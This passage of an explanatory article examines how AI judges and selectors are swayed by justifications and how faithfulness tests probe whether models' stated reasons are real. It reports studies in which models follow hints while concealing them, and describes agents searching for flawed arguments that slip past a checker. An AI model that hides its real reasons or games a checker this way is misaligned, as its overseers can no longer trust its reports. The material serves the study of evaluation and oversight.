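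However, the rewriting model had to keep the original evidence, invent no visual details and write 80 to 100 words, so the comparison shows only that adding rhetoric to a fixed argument makes little difference. An agent that can choose its evidence, or that has learned in training what a judge accepts, could be more persuasive than these rewrites.

### Separating discriminability from the acceptance threshold

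Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, measures how well a judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones separately from how strict or lenient the judge is. Suppose the judge forms an impression of how well supported each answer is. Right answers make a better impression on average than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, c, is how good an impression must be before the judge accepts the answer, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means that the judge leans towards acceptance.

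Writing W for the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R for the share of right answers that it rejects, the formulas are

d' = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, because half of the curve lies below its centre, and z(0.16) is about −1. The average rates for the 14 judges give these values:

| | z(W) | z(R) | d' | c |
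|---|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | z(0.424) = −0.192 | z(0.233) = −0.729 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | z(0.297) = −0.533 | z(0.126) = −1.146 | 0.61 | −0.84 |

The threshold (c) falls by about 0.38, while discriminability (d') rises by only about 0.08. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and then averaged the changes, so they report slightly different figures, a fall of 0.39 and a rise of 0.04. The judges became more willing to accept answers without clearly becoming better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

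The evidence that the threshold fell is stronger than the evidence that discriminability stayed the same. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in d' runs from −0.16 to +0.26. Since d' started at about 0.54, the data are compatible with it falling by more than a quarter or rising by nearly half.

The judges' overall accuracy fell slightly with justifications, from 58.3 per cent to between 56.4 and 56.7. The effect depends on the share of answers that are right. At the rates in the table, plain justifications would raise accuracy from about 70 to 76 per cent if four in five answers were right, and lower it from about 49 to 41 per cent if four in five were wrong. A designer who tested only on easy questions would therefore conclude that justifications help.

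Cai and colleagues also replaced the images with blank ones for 11 of the judges, which comes closest to testing the justifications on their own. These judges had only the justifications' descriptions of the images and their own general knowledge to go on. With plain justifications, they rejected 37.1 per cent of the wrong answers and 29.6 per cent of the right ones. That corresponds to a d' of about 0.21, up from 0.14 with neither image nor justification, so the justifications for right and wrong answers were evidently hard to tell apart.

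Two of the 14 judges did not become more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 67.7 per cent of the wrong answers with plain justifications and 61.5 per cent without them, while its rejection rate for right answers hardly changed. With justifications, GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers (38.5 per cent, up from 28.1) and fewer right ones (16.7 per cent, down from 22.6). Its d' rose by 0.50, but empty text alone raised it by 0.29, so the content of the justifications may explain less than half of the gain.

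Cai and colleagues ran the commercial models at the lowest reasoning setting available. A judge with more time to examine the image might resist better, but the experiment didn't test this for the strongest models. Justifications could also be more useful in fields where the judge can check them, such as mathematics, where it can verify each line of a derivation. A sentence about a chart only repeats what the judge could already see.

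### Strong and weak judges shift in opposite directions

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the reasoning behind it. The study tested ten judges on 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical. In the main results, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote the answers and the reasoning.

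On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of short factual questions, only 23.2 per cent of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the reasoning, the wrong answers it accepted fell from 22.0 to 5.8 per cent of all answers, while the right answers it rejected rose from 2.2 to 10.2 per cent. Tu and colleagues define these measures as shares of the wrong and of the right answers, but the figures add up only as shares of all answers. The table gives them converted to the shares as defined, with d' and c calculated from the converted rates.

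| Judge on NQ, without → with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → 0.64 |

Qwen3-8B, judging its own answers, became so lenient that it accepted 86 per cent of the wrong ones. When they saw the reasoning, all seven judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak accepted more wrong answers on this dataset, while the three strong judges, including GPT-4o, accepted fewer.

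With the reasoning shown, Claude's verdicts agreed with the reference answers 84.0 per cent of the time, up from 75.8. Tu and colleagues take the strong judges' results as a sign that they can find errors in the reasoning and judge better because of it. The calculation above suggests that the gain came from strictness instead. Claude and DeepSeek both became stricter, which raises agreement when more than three-quarters of the answers are wrong, and neither judge's d' rose. Claude rejected 44 per cent of the right answers, about 51 out of 116. With so few right answers, the apparent falls in d' could be chance, but these results give no evidence that the reasoning helped either judge separate right answers from wrong ones.

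On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same effect makes weak judges look good. Qwen3-8B answered 94.0 per cent of the problems correctly, so a judge that accepted all of its answers would be right 94.0 per cent of the time. When Qwen3-8B judged these answers itself, its verdicts were right 75.2 per cent of the time without the reasoning and 94.6 per cent with it. Seeing the reasoning also led it to accept more of the answers, 99.0 per cent in total.

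Some reasoning contains usable clues. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958, but the reference answer is 1957. Its reasoning mentions that some sources give 1957 for the first import before settling on 1958. Tu and colleagues present this as a case where strong judges found the error. A short justification written afterwards would probably have left out the conflicting date.

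When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, all the judges, including the strong ones, tended to accept more wrong answers. The strictness that strong judges showed towards a small model's reasoning therefore did not protect them against better writing.

Tu and colleagues then altered the reasoning directly. They first inserted statements that were true but irrelevant, which broke the flow, and then replaced these with false ones. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer after the first change, and more so after the second. It is reasonable to penalise false statements, but irrelevant true ones have no bearing on whether the answer is right, so the first result shows that judges also respond to how smoothly a text reads.

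### Caution prompts and solving the question first

To see whether a designer could offset the leniency with an instruction, Cai and colleagues added one of five single-sentence instructions to the prompt for 10 of their judges, with persuasive arguments beside the answers. Telling the judge to be conservative in accepting the answer worked best, followed by telling it to determine its own answer before verifying the candidate answer.

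| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Argument, no extra instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Argument, be conservative | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Argument, determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |

Cai and colleagues describe the improvements as 25 and 13 per cent, but these are relative figures, equal to gains of 6.0 and 3.1 percentage points. With either instruction, the judges still rejected less than the 40.2 per cent of wrong answers they had rejected without any argument. Judging by d' and c, calculated from the average rates, the instructions mainly made the judges stricter again and left their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about the same.

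Most of the gain from the conservative instruction came from two small models. Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B each rejected about 22 points more of the wrong answers, and the other eight judges improved by 2 points on average. Warning the judge that the text might bias or persuade it raised the average by less than 1 point, and asking it to summarize the argument first had no effect.

Having the judge solve the question first seems like the better remedy, because the judge can then compare its own answer with the candidate's. In this test, however, the prompt let the judges output only a letter for their verdict, so they couldn't write down a solution, and they saw the candidate's answer and the argument for it from the start. A fairer test would have the judge answer in a separate call before it sees any candidate's answer.

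A persuasive argument can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer when it knows the right one. Cai and colleagues collected 70 easy questions and gave each a deliberately wrong answer. The judges answered 93.2 per cent of the questions correctly on their own. They rejected 84 per cent of the wrong answers when no argument came with them, but about 77 per cent when a persuasive argument did. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5 per cent of the questions correctly, yet its rejection rate also fell by 7 points. Because the set contains no right answers, it can't show whether the arguments made the judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more willing to accept any answer.

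### What a change in the threshold means for a selector

The judges in both studies accepted or rejected one answer at a time, while a selector compares several. Conclusions about selection are therefore inferences that neither group tested directly.

Suppose a selector, using only its own knowledge, scores Doha 0.6 and Dubai 0.4. If each justification adds 0.3, the scores become 0.9 and 0.7, and Doha still wins. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. But if the Dubai agent's well-written justification adds 0.4 and the Doha agent's single flat sentence adds 0.1, Dubai wins by 0.8 to 0.7.

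The average rates from the image questions can be used to estimate roughly how much an unequal shift could matter. Under the signal detection model, the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one is Φ(D/√2), where D is the right answer's average impression minus the wrong one's, and Φ is the share of the standard normal curve below a given point. When both answers have justifications, or neither does, D is d'. When only one does, the shift is added to d' if that answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong.

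| Which answer has a plain justification | Chance that the right answer ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Neither | 65% |
| Both | 67% |
| Only the right one | 75% |
| Only the wrong one | 56% |

The estimate assumes that a justification makes an answer look better to the judge. The acceptance rates would look the same if the judge instead applied a lower standard to any answer with a justification, in which case the last two rows wouldn't apply. Real pools are also less extreme because every agent writes some justification, but a pool that mixes a fluent model with a terse one will fall between the equal and unequal cases.

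A rule with a pass mark can fail even when justifications raise every answer's score by the same amount. Suppose a system checks candidates in turn and reports the first to score at least 0.65. With scores of 0.6 and 0.4, neither answer passes, and the system can fall back on a vote or ask for more evidence. If justifications add 0.3 to both scores, both answers pass, and the system reports Dubai if it comes first. The same problem affects a rule that lets the judge overrule the majority whenever the judge's preferred answer scores above a fixed value. If a designer sets that value using answers without justifications, it will be too low once the agents add them.

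Cai and colleagues also collected judgments in other ways, which are only partly relevant to selection. Six open models rated the answers on numerical scales, as a selector does when it marks candidates one at a time. On a scale from 0 to 10, plain justifications raised the average rating of wrong answers from 66.5 to 79.0 per cent of the maximum and that of right answers from 81.6 to 91.4. The gap shrank from 15 to 12 points, but this may not mean that the models became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because right answers started near the top of the scale and had less room to rise. The averages also don't show how often a wrong answer outranked a right one to the same question.

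Combining the answer and its justification in one text made the effect stronger. With plain justifications and the original four verdicts, the average rating of wrong answers rose by 22.7 points, compared with 14.1 when they were separate. Agents often deliver their work as a single text, so it may be better to extract the answer and show it separately.

A further set of 120 questions, about objects in everyday photographs, was closer to the selector's task because each question had one right and one wrong answer, though the judges still saw them separately. A different model wrote all the justifications to the same length, which keeps differences in plausibility small. With plain justifications, the judges rejected 57.5 per cent of wrong answers, down from 73.0, and 4.0 per cent of right answers, down from 13.7. Calculated from these averages, d' rose from about 1.7 to 1.9, so a selector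 working from the same impressions might have ranked the answers slightly better, even though the judges accepted many more wrong ones.

To test whether justifications help in a particular system, the designer can extend the held-out test by having the selector rank each stored pool twice more, once with the answers alone and once with the justifications swapped. If the answers alone give the same rank AUC as the full candidates, the selector is relying on its own knowledge, and the designer can omit the justifications to save tokens. If the full candidates do better, the designer should check that the gain remains after a model has rewritten every justification in the same style and length. If it doesn't, the selector may only have learned which agent writes best, which doesn't help when that agent is wrong.

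## Checking whether a justification is sound and whether it is the real reason

Judges often accept wrong answers that come with plausible text, so a designer may want to test the justifications before a selector relies on them. Soundness and faithfulness (whether the justification is the agent's real reason) need separate tests. If an agent justifies the answer "Doha" by saying that Doha is the capital of Qatar, the designer can check in an atlas whether that argument is sound. To find out whether the agent actually used the argument, the designer has to run the agent again under changed conditions.

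### Three ways to check soundness

A judge that reads a long argument as a whole can miss one bad step. In step-by-step verification, the designer numbers the steps and the judge decides whether each one is true and follows from those before it. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, give an example from a mathematical olympiad problem about sequences. One step of a model's solution claims that every solution of

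rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0

other than r = 1 has an absolute value below 1. For k = 2 the equation is r² + r − 2 = 0, which factors into (r − 1)(r + 2) = 0, so r = −2 is a solution too. The rest of that part of the argument depends on the claim and fails with it. A reader can confirm the error in a minute without following the whole solution.

For factual claims, the checker compares each statement with a source. With an atlas, the checker can reject both the premise that Dubai is Qatar's capital and the rule that a country's largest city is always its capital. A judge might otherwise accept that rule because the conclusion is right. But even true statements may not support the answer. In the earlier question about the surname Tavarez, the figures on where the name is common were accurate but did not show where it came from.

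A computer can test the results of some arguments by running code. Simulating the printer from the earlier example minute by minute gives 96 pages, so the argument for 120 must contain a mistake. Execution is the best check where it is available, because it does not depend on a judge's opinion. However, it tests only the result, so it can miss a bad argument for a correct answer. For example, the agent with the false rule about large cities would pass because its answer was correct.

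### How often answers and reasons come apart

In an early study, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) found that sound explanations and correct answers go together, though loosely. They had models of the GPT-3 generation answer questions about short texts and explain their answers. The explanations often misstated the text or did not imply the answer. Answers were more likely to be right when people judged the explanation consistent with both the text and the answer.

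In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) measured how far this holds for more recent models. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made an altered copy of each by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. They asked each model to judge whether a definition was correct and explain why. For every model, they then read the explanations for 50 right and 50 wrong verdicts on the genuine definitions, and for another 50 of each on the altered ones.

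| Model | Genuine: right verdict, wrong reasoning | Genuine: wrong verdict, correct reasoning | Altered: right verdict, wrong reasoning | Altered: wrong verdict, correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 12% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 8% | 4% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 0% | 62% | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 16% | 14% | 12% | 44% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 16% | 2% | 2% | 40% |
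| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 2% | 0% | 22% |

Between 0 and 20 per cent of right verdicts came with wrong reasoning, and between 2 and 62 per cent of wrong verdicts came with correct reasoning. Each figure is a share of the 50 verdicts of that kind.

Ejaz and colleagues used the label "correct reasoning" when a model accurately criticized a genuine definition but held it to too strict a standard. They also used it when a model noticed the change in an altered definition but accepted the definition anyway. The label does not mean that the argument proved the wrong verdict. Some of these acceptances are defensible. For example, one altered definition says that standby elements stay inoperative "until a failure occurs", without adding that the failure is in a primary element, and many engineers would accept that.

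Correct reasoning is stronger evidence of a right verdict from some models than from others. Suppose half of a model's verdicts on genuine definitions are right. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives correct reasoning for 98 per cent of its right verdicts and 2 per cent of its wrong ones, so a verdict with correct reasoning has a 98 per cent chance of being right. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, the same calculation gives 62 per cent. A selector that gives correct reasoning the same weight from every agent will therefore trust some agents too much.

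Mathematical reasoning shows a similar overlap. Wang and colleagues collected 1,920 solutions by one model, Nemotron 3 Super, to the 30 problems of a 2026 mathematics competition, and had a panel of other models look for faults. The panel found at least one fault in 372 of the 384 solutions with a wrong answer, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with the right one. Overall, 80 per cent of the solutions had the right answer, compared with 98.8 per cent of those without a reported fault and 57.6 per cent of those with one.

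These percentages probably overstate what a selector would gain. Easy problems produce many right answers and few faults, so part of the association comes from differences between problems, but a selector compares solutions to the same problem. The reported faults are also the panel's opinions, so some of the 505 right answers may have had sound reasoning. A panel that can solve the problem may also look harder for faults when it sees a wrong answer.

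### How well models find a bad reason

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether a model recognises a wrong reason that it has just written for a right answer. They told ten models to answer a question correctly but explain the answer wrongly, without admitting that the explanation was wrong. The example in the prompt was that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. In a new prompt, the same model read the result and said whether the answer was correct and the reasoning incorrect or misleading. The models correctly said yes 79 per cent of the time on average. GPT-5 did so 47 per cent of the time (standard error 8 points), and GPT-4o did so every time.

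GPT-4o's perfect score is weak evidence that it can detect flaws, because yes is the expected reply in every case and a model that always said yes would also score 100 per cent. A no is also ambiguous, since the model may have missed the flaw or may never have written a real one. No one independently labelled the explanations, so the test measures a model's consistency with itself.

When the models had to write reasoning that left out a necessary step, they later called it incomplete only 46 per cent of the time. The prompt may have confused them. Its example of incomplete reasoning picks 11 as the prime number among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because only 11 is not divisible by 2 or 3. That argument is sufficient because it rules out the other three options, so a model that called such reasoning complete would be right.

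Being self-consistent does not make a model safe to rely on. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more self-consistent models also repeated more of a set of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes. The pattern held across models but not across topics within a model, and it weakened substantially without the test on incomplete reasoning. Because the study covered so few models, the result is only a reason for caution about letting an agent certify its own justification.

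#### Panels of models

Wang and colleagues tested fault-finding against human labels. They used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems in which people had marked the faulty steps. They scored each judge by balanced F1,

2RS / (R + S)

where R is the share of faulty steps that the judge finds and S is the share of sound steps that it leaves unmarked. A judge that marks everything scores zero, as does one that marks nothing. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Opus found 62.5 per cent of the faulty steps, which at that score means it left about 90 per cent of the sound ones alone, so most of its errors were missed faults.

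A panel of models missed fewer faults than a single model. In the Reasoning Jury, several models first list faults independently, giving the step, a description, the severity and the evidence for each. A moderator then runs a discussion among them until no new arguments come up. The moderator is not shown the problem or the solution, so that it does not become an extra judge. Five small and medium-sized open models scored 80.8 together, while the best of them scored 65.4 alone.

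The gain also appeared with a panel of three runs of the same open model, gpt-oss-120b. The panel scored 82.3, 13 points above the best single run. Checking all 200 solutions this way cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for one pass by Claude Opus 4.6.

Most of the improvement came from pooling the judges' lists. Marking a step as faulty if any judge had marked it worked almost as well as the discussion, and better in two of six panels. Requiring a majority to mark the same step found only 38 to 63 per cent of the faults. When judges notice different errors, a majority rule discards much of what they find.

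The scores measure only how well the faults were located. As a partial test of the descriptions, Wang and colleagues had Nemotron retry the 877 competition solutions in which the panel had found a fault. It was correct 71.2 per cent of the time when given only the locations of the faulty steps, and 76.2 per cent when also given a description of each fault and its severity. This suggests the descriptions contained some useful information, but not that each one was accurate.

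#### Missing steps are harder to find than wrong ones

Every model that Ejaz and colleagues tested was worse at detecting deleted phrases than replaced words. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 83.2 per cent of the definitions with replaced words and 48.4 per cent of those with a deleted phrase. Of the 69 altered definitions that every model accepted, 62 had a deleted phrase.

Strong models may miss a gap in a text because they fill it in from their own knowledge. One definition of demand paging, a way of managing computer memory, was altered to omit where the pages go. Opus accepted it, and its explanation described pages being loaded "into main memory", the missing detail. A selector could likewise supply a premise missing from an agent's argument and then credit the agent with it.

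Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, found the same weakness in judges that choose between two answers. In a difficult set of 139 pairs, one answer contained a planted error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 76.3 per cent, but it chose correctly only 36.7 per cent of the time when the error was a missing qualification, such as an exception to a legal rule. That is below chance, though there were only 30 such pairs. A model had also made the set harder by adding a small flaw to each better answer and true statements to each worse one, so some of the choices marked wrong may have been reasonable.

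A designer can make gaps easier to find by having the checker list what the conclusion requires before it reads the justification. The checker can then look for each item instead of waiting for something to seem wrong. The studies above did not test this method.

### Asking whether the reasons would work

The wording of the question put to a judge determines whether it notices that true reasons are not enough. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations of denied applications. Fixed rules reject an application, and a language model explains the decision from the rules and the application. The decision is always correct, but a useful explanation also tells the applicant what would have to change for approval.

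In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than the permitted $100,000 in assets and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone bars admission. A model's explanation that the family's assets are too high is true and cites the right regulation. But if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be turned down because of the home.

Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the separate sets of facts that are each enough for a denial, and let C be the facts that the explanation cites and the applicant could change. Changing the cited facts can reverse the decision only if

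C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

In words, the explanation must include at least one fact from every sufficient reason. Here the explanation cites only the assets (R₁), so it misses the home (R₂). If both reasons had shared a fact, citing that fact alone would have been enough.

Arunkumar V tested 20 models on 420 denials under seven sets of rules, covering software permissions and public benefits. Three judge models then rated samples of 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, and overall quality. An exact calculation from the rules showed which explanations could work. AUROC, calculated like rank AUC, is the chance that a judge rates a working explanation above one that fails, counting ties as half.

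| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, "Are the reasons true?" | AUROC, "Would acting on it work?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Most of the explanations did cite a real reason, so the judges were partly right to rate them as true. But asking the judges whether an explanation was true hardly separated the explanations that cited a real reason from those that did not (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). Asking about the outcome worked well only with a capable judge.

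A general question about quality also did well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for GPT-6 Luna, partly because the judge answered it right after the question about the outcome. When the judge answered each question in a separate call, on a sample of 700 explanations, the AUROC fell to 0.89 for the quality question and stayed at 0.97 for the outcome question.

Executing the proposed changes was a stricter test than any of the judges. For three open models, Arunkumar V had another model extract the exact changes proposed in each explanation, then reran the rules with those changes. When the prompt asked what the applicant should change, 81 to 86 per cent of the explanations contained a usable change, but following the advice got the request approved in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases.

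The printer problem shows why the same distinction could matter for selection. In the argument for 120 pages, the printing rate, the 10-minute length of the job and the multiplication are all correct. Checking only whether the statements are true therefore gives a selector no grounds to reject the answer, but a selector that works out how many pages would be in the tray after 10 minutes has to account for the pause. Arunkumar V's results concern advice on denials, so a designer would have to test whether asking a selector this kind of question also improves selection.

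### Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

None of these checks shows whether a justification is faithful. To test that, researchers mainly change something that should affect the answer if the stated reasons are the real ones, or something that should not, and see whether the answer changes.

#### The hint test

The hint test looks for an influence that the justification leaves out. With the World Cup question it would run as follows:

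1. Ask the agent the question and record its answer, say Doha.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a note that a professor believes the answer is Dubai.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Estimate how many answers would have changed to that option by chance, and allow for them.
5. Read the justifications in the remaining cases and count how many acknowledge using the hint.

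If the hint changed the answer but the justification presents Dubai as a fact of geography, the justification omits part of what produced the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced an early test of whether a model's stated reason is its real one. In one set-up, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct option always came first. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 followed such cues to wrong answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported the suggested answer, only one mentioned the cue.

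Models trained to reason at length before answering acknowledged hints more often, but still left out most of them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, so length was not a sign of faithfulness.

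The hint test can show that a justification leaves something out, but it can't show that a justification is complete, because it covers only the influences that the designer thought to add. A hint may also lead an agent to reconsider the question and find a real argument. That argument is then part of what caused the answer, even if the justification never mentions the hint.

#### The truncation test

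The truncation test asks whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all. For the printer problem, the designer would take these steps:

1. Record the agent's full reasoning and its answer, 96.
2. Cut the reasoning off after the first step, "The rate is 12 pages a minute", and make the agent answer at once.
3. Repeat with the cut after each later step, and also with no reasoning.
4. Plot how often the early answers match the final one over many questions.

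If the agent gives its final answer as often without its written reasoning as with it, the reasoning probably had little influence. If it gives that answer only after a particular step, such as adding 5 and 3, that step probably matters.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that reasoning changed models' answers less than 10 per cent of the time on three of eight sets of questions, including easy school science, but more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems. They also planted mistakes in the reasoning to see whether the answer followed them. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning.

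An agent whose answer stays the same when its reasoning is truncated may have had the answer from the start and written a correct argument for it, as a teacher does, so the result doesn't prove deception. The test also applies only to reasoning written before the answer, though a justification written afterwards may still describe the earlier process accurately. Many commercial models hide their reasoning or show only a summary, so the selector doesn't see the text that the test needs.

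#### Evidence from more recent models

The percentages from Chen, Benton and colleagues describe models from early 2025 and may not hold for later ones. The results of Ejaz and colleagues on later models show that a selector can see better explanations for verdicts that are no more accurate, though these results come from neither a hint test nor a truncation test. GPT-5.2 rejected 96.2 per cent of the altered definitions with its reasoning mode off and 96.1 per cent with it on. In the samples of correct rejections, the share with wrong reasoning fell from 12 per cent to zero.

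Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised a fault in a definition and then accepted the definition. Something other than the stated criticism could have decided the verdict, or the justification could be faithful and the standard lenient, if the model considered the fault too small to matter. To tell which, a designer would have to change the fault and check whether the verdict changes too.

### When the origin of a reason matters

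A selector that can check every step of an argument, or look up a citation, does not need to know how the agent found it. Rejecting a valid proof because the agent guessed the result and worked backwards, or copied it from a hint, would discard a good answer.

Other reasons are testimony, which the selector has to take on trust. An agent may write that it compared a figure with the annual report, that it tried three methods and all agreed, or that a scan looks abnormal to it. If the selector cannot see the report, the three attempts or the scan, the statement is useful only if the agent makes it more often when its answer is right than when it is wrong.

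The value of an agent's testimony can be measured as the ratio of how often it appears in right answers to how often it appears in wrong ones. If an agent claims to have checked a figure in 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, the claim doubles the odds that an answer is right. If it makes the claim in 80 per cent of both, the odds do not change, however sincere the claim sounds.

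Faithfulness matters as well as this ratio. A designer with enough questions whose answers are known can measure the ratio without asking what caused the claim, but the ratio may change on new questions. There is reason to expect the claim to remain informative only if the agent writes it because it made the comparison, rather than because good reports usually contain such a sentence. It is safer to replace the claim with a record, for example by having the system log each document the agent opens and show the log to the selector.

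Where an answer came from also matters when several agents seem to confirm one another. Five agents may give five different arguments for Dubai after reading the same misleading search result. The arguments look independent, but the conclusions all came from that result. A selector that counts the variety of arguments as support would overcount the evidence, as a vote does when agents share an error.

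Whether a selector can ignore how an agent arrived at a proof depends on how reliable the check is. Suppose a checker passes 5 per cent of flawed arguments. An agent that submits only the flawed argument it actually used has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If an agent has already settled on an answer and can try 20 different flawed arguments, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, assuming the checker's mistakes are independent. So unless the check is nearly perfect, a selector should be more suspicious of an argument that the agent searched for after choosing its answer. Limiting each agent to one attempt at the check reduces the problem.

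### The selector's own reasons

A selector usually explains its choice, and that explanation needs the same checks as the candidates' justifications before a designer treats it as a record of why one candidate won. Li and colleagues tested whether such explanations were sound, using seven judges. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question with one known error planted in it. Each judge compared this answer with a correct one, gave a short reason and then named the better answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the reason and decided whether it identified the planted error.

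Claude found that 622 of the 700 reasons given for correct choices named the planted error. A person reviewed the other 78 and judged that 10 of them also named it. The same person checked 42 of the reasons Claude had passed and agreed with Claude on all of them. By these counts, the judge failed to name the planted error in about 68 of the 700 correct choices, or one in ten. The reviewer could see Claude's decisions, which may have made agreement more likely.

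On items that at least one judge had got wrong, the share of correct choices with a sound reason ranged from 44 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples were tiny, and Gemini's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 11 to 78 per cent, so the ranking of judges means little. A more useful measure is how often a judge both chooses correctly and gives a sound reason. GPT-4o-mini gave a sound reason for 75 per cent of its correct choices in the sample, but it chose correctly so rarely that it did both on only about 20 per cent of all items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both on 77 per cent.

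A reason that names the planted error is sound, but it may not be what decided the choice. Swapping the order of the two answers works as a hint test for the selector. If the choice changes with the order and the stated reason mentions only content, the reason has left out a cause. On the 139 difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 76.3 per cent of the time overall and right in both orders on 71.2 per cent of pairs. If the overall figure averages the two orders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in only one order on about 10 per cent of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini on about 25 per cent. Li and colleagues scored only the reasons given in the original order, so they did not measure how the judges explained these reversals.

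A designer can also repair the fault that the selector names and ask it to choose again. If the selector rejected a candidate because of a wrong date, it should rate a version with the right date more highly. If its preference does not change, the date may not have been the real reason, but the candidate could also have had another fault that was enough to reject it. The selector should therefore list every fault it considers decisive, and the designer should repair them one at a time and then all together.

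## Letting the agents answer each other before the selection

A selector that can't find an error by itself may still recognise it when another agent points it out. In the printer problem, a selector may miss the error in "5 + 2 + 3 = 10 minutes." If the agent that answered 96 replies that the printer produces nothing during the pause, the selector only has to check that claim against the question.

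Suppose a selector notices the error in 30 per cent of wrong answers on its own. For the rest, a rival finds the error 80 per cent of the time, and the selector confirms it in 90 per cent of those cases. The share of wrong answers that the selector catches then rises to

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80

But rival agents can object to right answers too. If the selector accepts one in five invented objections, it could reject up to a fifth of the right answers it would otherwise have chosen. Rebuttal therefore helps only if the selector can tell valid objections from invented ones.

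### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two agents argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates as follows:

1. Each debater receives the question and the answer it must defend.
2. Both write an opening argument at the same time, without seeing the other's.
3. In each later round, both read everything written so far and write again.
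4. After a fixed number of rounds, usually three, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

In consultancy, a single agent, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. In most experiments, the consultant defends the right answer half of the time and a wrong one otherwise. No other agent contradicts the consultant, so the judge has to find any weaknesses in its argument by questioning it.

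Selecting among answers when the agents haven't replied to each other's justifications falls between consultancy and debate, like a debate that stops after the opening arguments. When a judge does better with debate than with consultancy, the reason may be the replies or just that the judge heard both sides. Only comparing full debates with debates without replies can show what the replies add to ordinary selection.

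### Early experiments with human readers

The first results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three quotations. Then 194 people judged the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments to the quotations gave no clear benefit.

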